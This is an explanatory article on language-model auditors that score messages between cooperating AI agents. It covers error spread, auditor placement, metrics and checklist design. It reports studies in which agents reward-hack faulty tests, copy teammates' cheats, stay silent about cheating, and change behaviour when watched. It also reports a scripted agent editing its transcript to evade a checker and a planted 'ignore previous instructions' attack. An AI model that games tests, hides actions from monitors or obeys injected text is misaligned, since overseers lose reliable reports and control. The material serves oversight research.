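# Scoring the messages between AI agents with a language-model auditor

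## Agents that exchange messages, and models that judge them

A message auditor is a language model that reads the messages AI agents send each other and scores each one against written principles, such as "do not state unsupported facts". It does none of the agents' work. It is meant to catch a bad message while the system is still running, ideally before other agents rely on it. Message auditing combines systems in which several AI agents divide up a task with the practice of using one language model to grade another's writing, which developed separately.

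An LLM agent is a large language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) counts tools, communication protocols and memory as part of that software. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that work on a task by exchanging messages. Some systems have a central orchestrator that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. In others, called "swarms", no agent is in charge and the agents exchange many messages with one another. In both, a message is any output of one agent that at least one other agent will read, such as a line of chat or a file in a shared folder.

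### How one false message travels

Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon for a three-night conference trip and mentions that the dates may change. Three agents handle the request: a planner, a researcher and a booking agent. The planner asks the researcher for a hotel with free cancellation. The researcher replies that the Hotel Aurora costs €180 a night and allows free cancellation up to 48 hours before arrival. The price is correct, but that rate is non-refundable.

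That reply is now in the planner's context, the text a model reads when it writes. The planner drafts an itinerary with instructions to book the Aurora today and cancel if the dates change. The booking agent receives the itinerary with the researcher's note attached, so it receives the false claim twice, as a statement about the hotel and as the reason for an instruction. It pays €540, and its last message accurately reports three nights booked and gives the correct confirmation number. Someone who checked only the final output would find nothing wrong until the conference moved.

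In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent "adopts" a falsehood if its output implies the falsehood, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. By this definition, the booking agent adopts the claim about cancellation, because its payment depends on the claim even though it never repeats it. Reid and colleagues argue that this is typical, since an LLM agent tends to accept a dubious result as a premise where a human colleague might question it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that repetition makes the problem worse by acting as social reinforcement, and that storage does too, because an unverified claim in shared memory can resurface in later work.

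Xie and colleagues planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data migration in six popular multi-agent frameworks and tracked which agents came to rely on it. In five of the six, every agent did, even in some set-ups that included a reviewer or quality-assurance role. In their model, if one message from an agent that holds the falsehood persuades another agent with probability β, then messages from *k* such agents persuade it with probability 1 − (1 − β)<sup>k</sup>. They estimated β at 0.37 for systems in which all agents talk to each other, which gives an agent a 37% chance of adopting the falsehood with one neighbor that holds it and a 75% chance with three.

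How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In the framework LangGraph, a falsehood reached the whole system when it began with the supervising agent, but 9.7% of it when it began with a worker. In the Lisbon case the planner is the hub, so the researcher's mistake spreads only if the planner adopts it. Xie and colleagues put their notice in the first agent's own instructions, which an agent has little reason to doubt. Their experiment therefore measures how errors spread once an agent holds them, and provides little evidence of how often agents come to hold them.

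*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence pointing the other way. In its 500 chains of two or three agents, on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes, each agent received everything the earlier ones had written. Later agents corrected or weakened individual claims in 54.6% of the transitions from one agent to the next, and amplified errors in only 7.3%. But they also deleted or wrongly "corrected" some sound claims, and factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

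The most likely explanation for the difference between the two studies is what the later agents could check. A model knows a fair amount about photosynthesis, so it can check some claims about it, but it has only the message to go on when the subject is a company's data migration or tonight's terms at one hotel.

### Behavior spreads too

Agents can pass each other more than false facts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that just returns the answer a test expects, and told agents to abort and explain if they got stuck. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

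Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code. Software marked each entry "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see six neighbors' code without labels. There, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

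One follow-up experiment should worry anyone who plans to rely on an auditor, because agents copied cheats that a reviewer had correctly rejected. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The entries stayed in the file with their labels, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them copied the cheat anyway. Timing also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

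Most of the experiments behind these numbers used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a coding problem with one bad test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when shown a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. So contagion depends heavily on the model. It is not yet known whether other breaches, such as disregard for someone's privacy, spread in the same way. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied goals and ideologies that agents pass on through ordinary messages and save in files, where they survive a wipe of the agent's context. Its findings hint that contagion extends beyond coding. Agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas resisted them.

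### Language models as judges

There will be too many of these messages for people to read them all. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes it as plausible that interactions between agents will eventually outnumber those that involve humans. The second ingredient is therefore an LLM-as-judge, a large language model that scores or classifies text in place of a human rater.

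The name "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023. Until then, researchers graded machine-written text with human raters, who are slow and expensive, or with formulas such as BLEU, which measure the overlap between an output and a reference text and work poorly when a question has many good answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) instead asked GPT-4 to grade the answers of chat assistants. Others were trying similar things, but this was the first systematic study. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 human votes, most of them from graduate students, on answers to 80 open-ended questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans themselves.

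*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic set-up as ŷ = J(*x*, *C*). The judge J receives an item *x* and some context *C*, and returns a verdict ŷ. The designer chooses the context, which might include grading criteria, the original question or a reference answer. The verdict may be a score, a preference or a written critique. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for judging single answers gave GPT-4 the question, the answer, a list of qualities to consider and instructions to be impartial. GPT-4 had to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so that a program could extract the number.

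In the trip example, *x* is the researcher's message about the Aurora. *C* might contain the principle "do not state unsupported facts", the planner's question and the hotel page the researcher had retrieved. A good judge would return a low score and point to the word "non-refundable" on the page. Without the page in *C*, it could do little more than guess. In a survey that covers judges that can search or run code before they decide, You and colleagues see this dependence on supplied evidence as the main limit of the method. Even a small addition to the context can help. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 marked wrong answers to a set of math questions correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had it first solve each problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

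A judge can also compare. In the pairwise format it receives one question and two answers, and returns the better one or a tie. Comparison is better at picking up small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected its results to hold steadier than absolute scores when the judge model changes. The cost is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Six chatbots make 15 pairs; 1,000 messages make 499,500. (Pairwise verdicts can also flip when the two answers swap places, one of several judge biases that complicate matters.)

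Comparison has more serious problems than cost when an auditor must judge a stream of messages. The researcher sends only one message about the hotel, so there is no other version to compare it with. Even if there were, comparison would still pick a winner if both versions contained invented facts. An auditor has to decide whether a particular message breaks a particular principle, so it needs to score each message against a fixed standard. A threshold can then turn the score into a flag, the auditor's decision that a message needs action or review. In the 2023 data, single-item scoring matched human votes about as often as pairwise comparison did, with ties excluded. But Zheng and colleagues were measuring helpfulness and, by their own account, largely neglected safety, so their agreement figures lend little support to a judge that scores messages for fairness or manipulation.

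An auditor also differs in timing from most earlier work on failures in multi-agent systems. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes that work as diagnosis after the fact, in which the run has already failed and the task is to find the responsible agent and step from the whole transcript. A real-time auditor sees only the prefix, the part of the run that has happened so far, and must judge it without knowing the outcome, but it can act before the booking agent pays.

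### Measuring an auditor

Evaluating an auditor requires comparing its flags with trusted labels, usually from human reviewers. For example, the reviewers might consider 20 out of 1,000 messages to be violations, while the auditor flags 40.

| | Reviewers: violation | Reviewers: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flags | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Auditor does not flag | 5 | 955 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

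Recall is the share of violating messages that the auditor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real violations, here 15 of 40, or 37.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the auditor flags, here 25 of 980, or about 2.6%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. An auditor can leave more than 97% of acceptable messages unflagged and still be wrong in most of its flags, because acceptable messages far outnumber violating ones.

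F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.50 for this auditor. F1 is low if either one is low. An auditor that flagged all 1,000 messages would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. The plain average of those is 0.51, but F1 is only 0.04.

Precision is the easiest of these to measure, since it requires labels only for the flagged messages. In the first experiment of Vaid's study, readers confirmed 78% of the cheats that an automatic detector had flagged, a precision of 0.78. After a revision, precision rose to at least 0.994 in the next six experiments. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to read the messages that the auditor did not flag. Vaid had the readers check a random 10% of those too.

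Raw agreement, the share of messages on which the auditor and reviewers give the same verdict, is misleading when violations are rare. The auditor in the table agrees with the reviewers on 970 of 1,000 messages, or 97%. A useless auditor that never flags anything would agree with them on 980, or 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. The formula is κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater flagged at random at its own rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. For the auditor that never flags, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the auditor in the table, *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.04 × 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.98 = 0.9416, and kappa is 0.0284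 / 0.0584, or about 0.49.

The same habit of mind helps with the 2023 results. Zheng and colleagues print the agreement between two random judges beside their figures: 50% when they leave ties out and 33% when they count them. Measured against those baselines, GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans corresponds to a corrected value of about 0.70, and its 66% agreement with ties included to about 0.49. (This is a cruder correction than Cohen's, which uses each rater's actual habits.)

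Kappa also depends on the share of violations in the data. If the auditor in the table scored a batch with 200 violations per 1,000 messages instead of 20, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its kappa would rise from 0.49 to about 0.77 and its precision from 37.5% to 88%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of violations than live traffic, so an auditor can score much better in a published evaluation than in actual use.

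## Where the auditor sits and what it can do

In the trip example, the researcher sends the planner its note about the Hotel Aurora, which contains the false claim about cancellation. If the auditor intercepts the note and holds it, the planner may never read the claim. If the auditor only receives a copy while the original goes through, the planner reads the claim at once, and the auditor can only try to limit the damage.

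### Four placements

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) describes four places to put an auditor, called a Sentinel Agent.

| Placement | Messages the auditor sees | Can it stop a message before delivery? | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside one agent ("sidecar") | Those that this agent sends and receives | Yes | The time of the check, for this agent only |
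| Gateway ("proxy") | All that pass between agents | Yes | The time of the check, for every message |
| Listener | Copies of all messages in the shared channel | No | Almost none |
| Mix | Depends on the parts | Yes, on routes with a sidecar or gateway | Only on those routes |

A sidecar runs on the same machine as the agent it accompanies. A sidecar beside the researcher could hold back the note about the Aurora, but the planner's instruction to the booking agent would never pass through it. One beside the booking agent could stop that instruction just before payment, but by then the planner would have built an itinerary on the mistake. Full coverage therefore requires a sidecar for each agent.

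A gateway handles both messages and applies the same policy to each. But a slow gateway slows the whole team, and if the gateway fails, either the agents can no longer talk or their messages go through unchecked. The designer has to choose in advance which of these happens.

A broadcast auditor receives a copy of every message in the system. This helps it detect patterns that no single message reveals, such as two agents working together against the user. But the planner receives the researcher's note at the same time as the auditor, so the auditor cannot stop the note from reaching the planner.

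None of these placements guarantees that the auditor sees the hotel page. The researcher retrieved the page with a tool, and the other agents see it only if the researcher passes it on, so even a broadcast auditor needs access to the researcher's tool results.

### Blocking or listening

Gosmar and Dahl treat when the auditor checks a message as a separate choice from where the auditor sits. In "pre-validation", a message waits until the auditor has approved it. In "passive listening", the auditor checks a copy and flags problems afterwards. A layered system uses pre-validation for the most serious threats and passive listening for the rest. An auditor at a gateway therefore doesn't have to block messages, but one that only receives copies can't block them.

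The extra stop itself adds very little time. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, timed handoffs between coding agents that used the Open Floor Protocol, a standard format for conversations among agents from different vendors. The program that managed the agents' turns timed each handoff from just before it built the request until it had read the reply, then subtracted the time the agent had spent on its model call. The median remainder was 7.2 milliseconds per handoff, and three handoffs took 0.11% of the pipeline's running time. That is a lower bound, since all the agents ran on one machine without encryption or authentication, but even a hundredfold increase would add only about two seconds to a run of about twenty seconds.

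Most of the delay at a gateway therefore comes from the check. On a laptop, Gosmar and Dahl's fixed rules took well under a millisecond per message, while a local language model took several seconds to inspect each one. In the Lisbon case, three messages pass between the agents before the booking agent pays, so the user would have to wait for three of these model inspections.

An auditor that only listens can act too late, as a log from Gosmar and Dahl's prototype shows. The prototype audits three agents as they plan a simulated trip to New York. At 20:00:44 a vendor agent posted a planted attack, which told the others to ignore their previous instructions and book a nonrefundable flight. The auditor raised an alert about ten seconds later, and the vendor's quarantine took effect 14 seconds after the attack. By then the agents had posted four more messages. Two came from the vendor, and one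 of these gave a phone number and email address for payment details.

An auditor can sometimes prevent harm even if it flags a message after delivery. In the Lisbon case, the serious harm comes when the booking agent pays €540. If the planner takes 20 seconds to write its itinerary and the auditor flags the researcher's note within ten, the payment can still be stopped, as long as some part of the system can halt the booking agent. This team could sensibly combine a listener on the whole conversation with a blocking check on the few messages that can trigger a payment.

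### Who acts on a flag

In Gosmar and Dahl's design, the auditor only detects problems. A separate component, the coordinator, decides how to respond. The coordinator also writes the policy, including the rules and thresholds, and distributes it to the auditors. It can compare alerts from several auditors and consider information that a single message does not show, such as how close the booking agent is to paying.

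The auditor's label for a problem can be a poor guide to the right response. Gosmar and Dahl's main model, Gemma 4, which is small and open, detected 44 of 50 identity attacks but assigned only 8 of the 50 to the identity category. It labeled most of the others as prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that an agent reads. A system that automatically revoked credentials for one category and quarantined agents for the other would often choose the wrong response.

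This division of labor is older than language-model agents. Runtime verification is a software-engineering technique that checks a program against a formal specification while the program runs. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a team of agents that helped hospital staff allocate beds. A component called a sniffer copied every message between agents, and a monitor compared each copy with the rules. If a message broke a rule, a separate agent warned the agents involved. One rule required that after agent A asked agent B a question, the next message had to be B's answer to A. The researcher's note about the Aurora would satisfy that rule because it is an answer from the right agent at the right time. The rule gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only the form of the exchange, not whether the answer is true.

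*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for alerts and decisions. An auditor that suspects an agent marks it "under review". The coordinator then clears the agent, reduces its permissions or quarantines it. The coordinator can overrule the auditor but not vice versa, and the audited agent cannot clear its own status. The auditors also send regular signals to show that they are running. If an auditor stops sending them, the coordinator should restrict the agents that auditor was watching until coverage returns. The protocol is still a first draft, and no standards body has adopted it.

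The coordinator's options depend partly on where the auditor sits. With any placement, it can log the flag or warn the planner that the hotel page describes the rate as non-refundable. It can pause the booking and ask a human, or quarantine the researcher so that the other agents stop receiving its messages. Quarantine makes sense for a hijacked agent but is harsh for one honest mistake, because the team loses its only source of hotel information.

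A blocking auditor also lets the system withhold the note or return it for revision. *MASRubric* (2026) uses a gate that passes a message, sends it back or withholds it. After delivery, deleting the note from the shared chat would not remove it from the planner's context. The planner would need a correction, and so would the booking agent if it had already received the itinerary.

Returning a message for revision relies on good feedback. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) kept the judge the same and varied what it could see. When the judge lacked material it needed, revising answers based on its feedback left them worse than the originals. An auditor that can't see the hotel page might tell the researcher to remove the correct price and leave the cancellation terms alone.

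### Who should see the verdict

Gosmar and Dahl's prototype posts its alerts in the shared conversation, where every agent can read them. But the example alert in their paper contains the full text of the vendor's malicious instruction, so an alert like that would deliver the attack to everyone a second time. Vaid found that agents copied cheats already labeled "rejected", which suggests that labeling the instruction as malicious may not stop agents from following it. Gosmar and colleagues' protocol avoids the problem by publishing only an agent's status and a short reason code.

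The sender needs to know what to fix, but giving it the score as well gives it a target to optimize for. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote essays and, under a different prompt, scored and commented on them. As the writer revised in response, the scores diverged from those of human raters who used the same criteria. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes this problem from the judge's bias, because it depends on what a system does when it optimizes against a biased judge.

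Agents may start trying to satisfy the check before they have seen any verdicts. Vaid found that agents cheated much more when a sentence in their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone with this instruction, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, compared with 7% of lone agents in the first experiment.

It is less clear what happens when agents merely know that someone is checking. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 60 coding tasks that no honest program could pass, and it cheated on 22. When Ghosh added a sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript to look for cheating, it cheated on 8. Its success on solvable tasks did not change. (A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests worked even better and left one cheat.)

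Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found something closer to the opposite. They ran 420 teams on similarly impossible tasks, forbade the agents to discuss their own tasks with one another, and told half the teams that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. Those teams had twice as much forbidden discussion as the rest. Ghosh's notice said the reviewer would look for cheating, while this one said only that a human reviewed the chat. Some agents may also have taken the auditor's presence as a reason to explain the broken test in the chat, but that is a guess.

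Agents can also write differently when they believe they are being watched. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that, in 100 debates between agents, those that believed university researchers were observing them used a more varied vocabulary than those that believed nobody was. An auditor tested on agents that were unaware of it might therefore perform differently once agents know about it.

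None of these experiments showed agents a running score on written principles, so the case for hiding the scores is indirect. It still seems strong enough to hide them by default. The researcher should get the specific objection and the evidence for it, the planner and booking agent should get a short correction, and only the coordinator and human reviewers should see the scores.

### The record of each check

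Reviewers need much more information than the agents do. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simple test for the records of trading agents, which is whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The test works just as well for an auditor's records. For the note about the Aurora, a record that passes might contain the following.

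| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender and recipients | Researcher to planner |
| Message | Full text and time sent |
| Context shown to the auditor | The planner's question and the hotel page |
| Principle | "Do not state unsupported facts" |
| Score | 2 out of 10, with a flag at 4 or below |
| Reason | The page lists the €180 rate as non-refundable |
| Auditor version | Model, prompt and settings |
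| Action | Coordinator warned the planner, with the time |

Nobody can diagnose an auditor's mistake without knowing what context it saw, yet the context is easy to leave out of the record. If the auditor approved the note without seeing the hotel page, it needs to be given the page, but if it had the page, the model or the prompt needs work. The model version matters too because, as Ren and colleagues point out, vendors update hosted models, so a reviewer who repeats the check next month may be using a different auditor. Gosmar and Dahl's example alert includes the message, the matching rule, the model's raw output and the times, but it has no field for the model version or for any context shown alongside the message.

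The system should also keep records of messages that passed, because reviewers need them to estimate recall. Stored scores also let Gosmar and Dahl test new thresholds without rerunning the models.

The audited agents must not be able to alter any of this. Ren and colleagues argue that a record an agent can rewrite is only self-report, however detailed. Ghosh demonstrated the danger with a scripted agent that edited the transcript on its own machine. A single edit hid two actions from a simple keyword checker that stood in for a judge. A signed log of the agent's tool calls, stored where the agent could not reach it, still contained both actions. A real model, Sonnet 5.5, never edited its transcript in 40 trial runs, so the demonstration shows that tampering can work but not that current agents do it.

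A more immediate problem is that agents may simply not mention their cheating. In Ghosh's main experiments, Sonnet and Opus did not volunteer that they had cheated in any of the 52 cases, although every cheating agent admitted it when Ghosh asked for a final report. A protected log helps, but a person or a program still has to interpret it. Fixed rules applied to the log caught 27 of 55 cheats, while a language-model judge caught all 55.

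The auditor should not be able to edit the log either. For trading firms, Ren and colleagues recommend an auditor with read-only access that runs on a different model family from the agents it checks, so they are less likely to share blind spots. US rules already require broker-dealers to keep electronic records on write-once storage or with an audit trail that can restore an altered original. The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. Neither settles whether an agent's prompts and retrieved documents count as records that a firm must keep. Keeping them also creates a privacy risk, because a complete log is a second copy of everything the agents wrote, including the traveler's personal details.

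## Turning principles into scores

An auditor's score for the researcher's note about the Hotel Aurora depends on what the principle "be honest" means. The researcher wrote that a rate came with free cancellation when it didn't, but may have misread the page. The note may well pass if honesty means not stating what you believe to be false, though the auditor can only guess what the researcher believed. It fails if honesty means stating only what the evidence supports. Honesty might also cover omissions. A note that gave the price and left out the cancellation terms would contain nothing false, yet the planner could draw the same wrong conclusion.

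Models given the same principles can judge the same response differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied. Claude flagged 48.1% of them as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.42. The researchers had generated the requests to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably agree more often about everyday messages.

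In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 found no violation, because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude found one, because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, about how banks assess loans, o3 was stricter and objected that the answer lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Since neither judge was always stricter, changing one judge's threshold would not make them agree, and the principles themselves have to be more specific.

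For the trip, a designer could replace "be honest" with three criteria:

- Does every price, date and cancellation term match the page that the researcher retrieved?
- Does the message present a guess as a confirmed fact?
- Does it leave out a condition on the page that would affect the booking?

An auditor with access to the hotel page can answer each of these questions for a single message, and a human reviewer can check the answer. But the three criteria don't fully cover honesty, because a message could satisfy all of them and still mislead, for example by describing a noisy room as "lively".

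### One word, four numbers or a checklist

The shortest verdict is a single word for the whole message. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against hijacked agents in which the auditor's prompt allows only "True" or "False" as the answer. The prompt lists three dimensions to judge (health, relevance and accuracy) and sets two conditions. The content must be "mentally and socially healthy", and it must be logical and complete the task correctly.

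One word is quick to generate, and speed is the point of the design, in which small models clear most messages and pass the doubtful ones to a panel of larger models. But a "False" for the researcher's note would not tell the coordinator whether the note was abusive, irrelevant or wrong. The wording also suits final answers better than ordinary messages. The planner's opening question to the researcher completes no task, so an auditor that took the prompt literally would have to fail it. (In Wang and colleagues' experiments every agent proposed an answer to the same question, so this problem did not arise.)

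A system can instead give each principle its own score. In *COMPASS* (Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues, 2026), a small language model rates requests to an AI system on digital sovereignty, carbon use, legal compliance and ethics. For each principle, the model returns a number from 0 to 1 and a short explanation. The prompt for digital sovereignty describes five points on the scale, from 0 for a completely foreign-controlled solution to 1 for local technology, hosting and governance. It also encourages precise values in between, such as 0.53.

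Although the scale was continuous, the judge mostly used four values. It rated ten requests on each dimension, once with a reference document and once without, and gave 77 numerical scores in all. Seventy of these were exactly 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and 44 were exactly 0.5. No score fell between 0.25 and 0.5, so every threshold in that range would have flagged the same requests.

With the reference document, scores changed for some principles. Compliance fell by 0.25 for five of the ten requests, and sovereignty rose by 0.25 for five. Dessureault and colleagues have not yet compared the scores with human ratings, so it is unclear which set is better, and some of the changes may be chance because the judge's answers were partly random. Their prompt also has a flaw that is easy to copy by accident. It lists insufficient information under both the score 0 and "N/A", so missing evidence can count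 either as the worst possible result or as no result. An auditor that can't see the hotel page, for example, needs a separate "cannot tell" answer.

Graded scores work better when each grade has a concrete description. Zhang and colleagues found that models often gave unreliable results when asked directly for a number. For another part of their study, they therefore had a model describe a range of possible responses to each request, from one that strongly opposed a given value (0) to one that strongly favored it (6). The model then matched each real response to the closest description.

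The third format is a list of yes/no criteria. The table compares all three on the note about the Aurora.

| Format | Possible verdict on the note | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | False | Something is wrong |
| One score per principle | Accuracy 0.5, privacy 1, relevance 1 | The problem concerns accuracy |
| Yes/no criteria | Price matches the page: yes. Cancellation terms match: no | Which claim is wrong |

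A yes/no answer does not record how serious a violation is. A wrong cancellation policy and a price that is off by one euro would each produce a single "no". Yes/no criteria still seem the best default for an auditor, because a person can check each answer against the message, and the designer can account for severity when deciding what each "no" should trigger.

### Criteria from failed runs

People who write criteria tend to cover only the failures they can foresee. *MASRubric* instead derives its criteria from failures that have already happened. Each criterion has four fields. The table paraphrases one criterion from its mathematics bank and shows an invented counterpart for the trip beside it.

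| Field | Mathematics | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Coverage percentage misunderstanding | Terms of the wrong rate |
| Diagnostic definition (the misconception behind the error) | Confusion about how percentage coverage and total cost combine | Taking a hotel's general cancellation policy to apply to every rate |
| Applicability condition (when to check) | The problem involves percentage coverage and asks for the savings | The message gives cancellation terms for a particular rate |
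| Inspection directive (what to check) | Whether the agent considered the full cost before applying the percentage | Whether the page lists those terms for that exact rate |

To build the bank, the researchers ran a team of agents on 4,000 training problems with known answers and kept the runs that ended in a wrong answer. The agents used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, then read each agent's output together with that agent's role and the reference solution. It looked for every separate error, up to a small limit, and turned each into a general criterion. It wrote no criteria for an agent whose own work was sound, even though the run had failed.

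Failed runs repeat the same mistakes, so the bank would soon fill with near-duplicates without a filter. For each new criterion, the system found the 20 most similar ones already in the bank, and another model added the new one only if it described a distinct error. The final banks held 2,000 criteria for mathematics and 2,545 for code.

Mining of this kind depends on an answer key, which makes it hard to apply to ethical principles. A program can check a math answer more easily than it can detect a privacy violation, because the team may book the right hotel even though one agent sent the traveler's passport number to a vendor who didn't need it. People would have to find and label such runs first.

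The auditor can't check each new message against 2,000 criteria, so it first describes in keywords what kind of problem the agent is working on and what the agent is doing. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, then finds the 20 criteria whose applicability conditions best match that description. The auditor reads those 20 and keeps at most five for mathematics or three for code. In the math experiments, it kept 2.9 on average. The search uses applicability conditions because the auditor knows the agent's situation at this stage but not whether the message contains an error.

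The auditor then judges the message once for each criterion. Under its prompt, it must presume that the agent is right. Before it gives a verdict, it must quote the faulty passage, explain the fault, propose a specific correction and estimate whether that correction would change the final answer. It may report a violation only if it has a correction and expects it to change the answer. This rule protects agents from quibbles about style, but it would be wrong for many principles. For example, the auditor would not report the leaked passport number, since removing the number would not change the booking.

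### From verdicts to a decision

The next step is to combine the verdicts into a satisfaction rate:

*p* = 1 − (number of violated criteria / number of criteria checked)

If *p* reaches the threshold, the message passes. Otherwise the agent receives the reasons for each violation and revises its message, up to three times. If the last version is still below the threshold, the system withholds it. *MASRubric* set the threshold at 60% for mathematics and 100% for code.

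Suppose an auditor checks the researcher's note against five criteria.

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The price matches the hotel page | Satisfied |
| The cancellation terms match the page for this rate | Violated |
| The message answers the planner's question | Satisfied |
| The message identifies its source | Violated |
| The message names the hotel and the currency | Satisfied |

Two violations give *p* = 1 − 2/5 = 60%, so the note passes and the false claim reaches the planner. If the price were wrong too, *p* would be 40%, and the note would go back to the researcher.

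This bad outcome occurs because the formula weights all five criteria equally. The missing source counts as much as the mistake that costs the user €540. The number of criteria also matters. At a threshold of 60%, a message can violate two criteria out of five, or one out of three or four, and still pass, but it can't violate any out of one or two. A message with the same false claim could therefore pass or fail depending on what else the auditor decided to check. If no criterion applies, as happened in 0.6% of the math audits, the formula divides by zero, and the designer has to decide separately what happens to the message.

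Overlapping criteria also distort scores, because a single error can count once for each criterion in the bank that covers it. One case in *MASRubric* concerns a regular nine-sided shape with sides of length 2, enlarged by a border one unit wide. The perimeter of the enlarged shape is 18 + 2π, but an agent used the wrong angle for the rounded corners and got 18 + 7π. The auditor selected five criteria, all concerning the same corner calculation, and found all five violated, for a score of 0%.

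The same case shows that a correct decision can be based on poor verdicts. One of the five objections cited another agent's claim, which the audited agent had already rejected. The feedback did not identify the right angle, and the revised message gave the same wrong answer. The second audit found two of five criteria satisfied, named the right angle and supplied the correct perimeter, so the auditor was close to solving the problem itself. The agent adopted that perimeter and then passed all five checks. Two of those checks were new, so the scores from successive rounds do not measure progress on a fixed test.

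### What the checklist improved

The researchers tested the method on nine math benchmarks and four coding benchmarks. In teams with a fixed order of speakers, average math accuracy rose by 1.59 percentage points, from 51.15% to 52.74%. In teams where a model chose the next speaker, it rose by 2.83 points, from 50.86% to 53.69%. Average coding accuracy rose by 1.74 points, from 46.63% to 48.37%.

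The math averages give a 30-problem benchmark the same weight as one with 1,319 problems. More than half of the 2.83-point gain comes from five more correct answers on two small benchmarks. Over all 3,048 problems, the audited team solved about 45 more than the unaudited one, a gain of roughly 1.5 points. That is modest for a method that used 2.63 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models process). The auditor accounted for about half of those tokens.

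In that experiment, the auditor examined 18,270 messages. It accepted 15.4% after at least one revision and withheld 1.4%, and nearly all the rest passed the first check. The auditor intervened more often on harder problems. On the easiest benchmark, 94.2% of messages passed the first check, compared with 52.7% on the hardest.

The researchers also changed one setting at a time to see which parts of the method mattered.

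| Version | Average math accuracy |
|---|---|
| No auditor | 50.86% |
| Standard: up to five matching criteria, 60% threshold | 53.69% |
| Up to three criteria | 52.55% |
| Up to seven criteria | 51.39% |
| 40% threshold | 51.27% |
| 100% threshold | 52.31% |
| One to five random criteria | 51.65% |
| One generic criterion | 52.35% |
| Near-duplicates left in the bank | 52.32% |

Results dropped when the number of criteria rose to seven, which *MASRubric* attributes to distraction by less relevant checks. The two threshold results also make sense, since a low threshold lets more errors through and a strict one lets a single mistaken verdict trigger a revision. But these differences are about as small as the main gain, and the standard settings did best on the same benchmarks that produced the headline results, so some of their lead may be luck.

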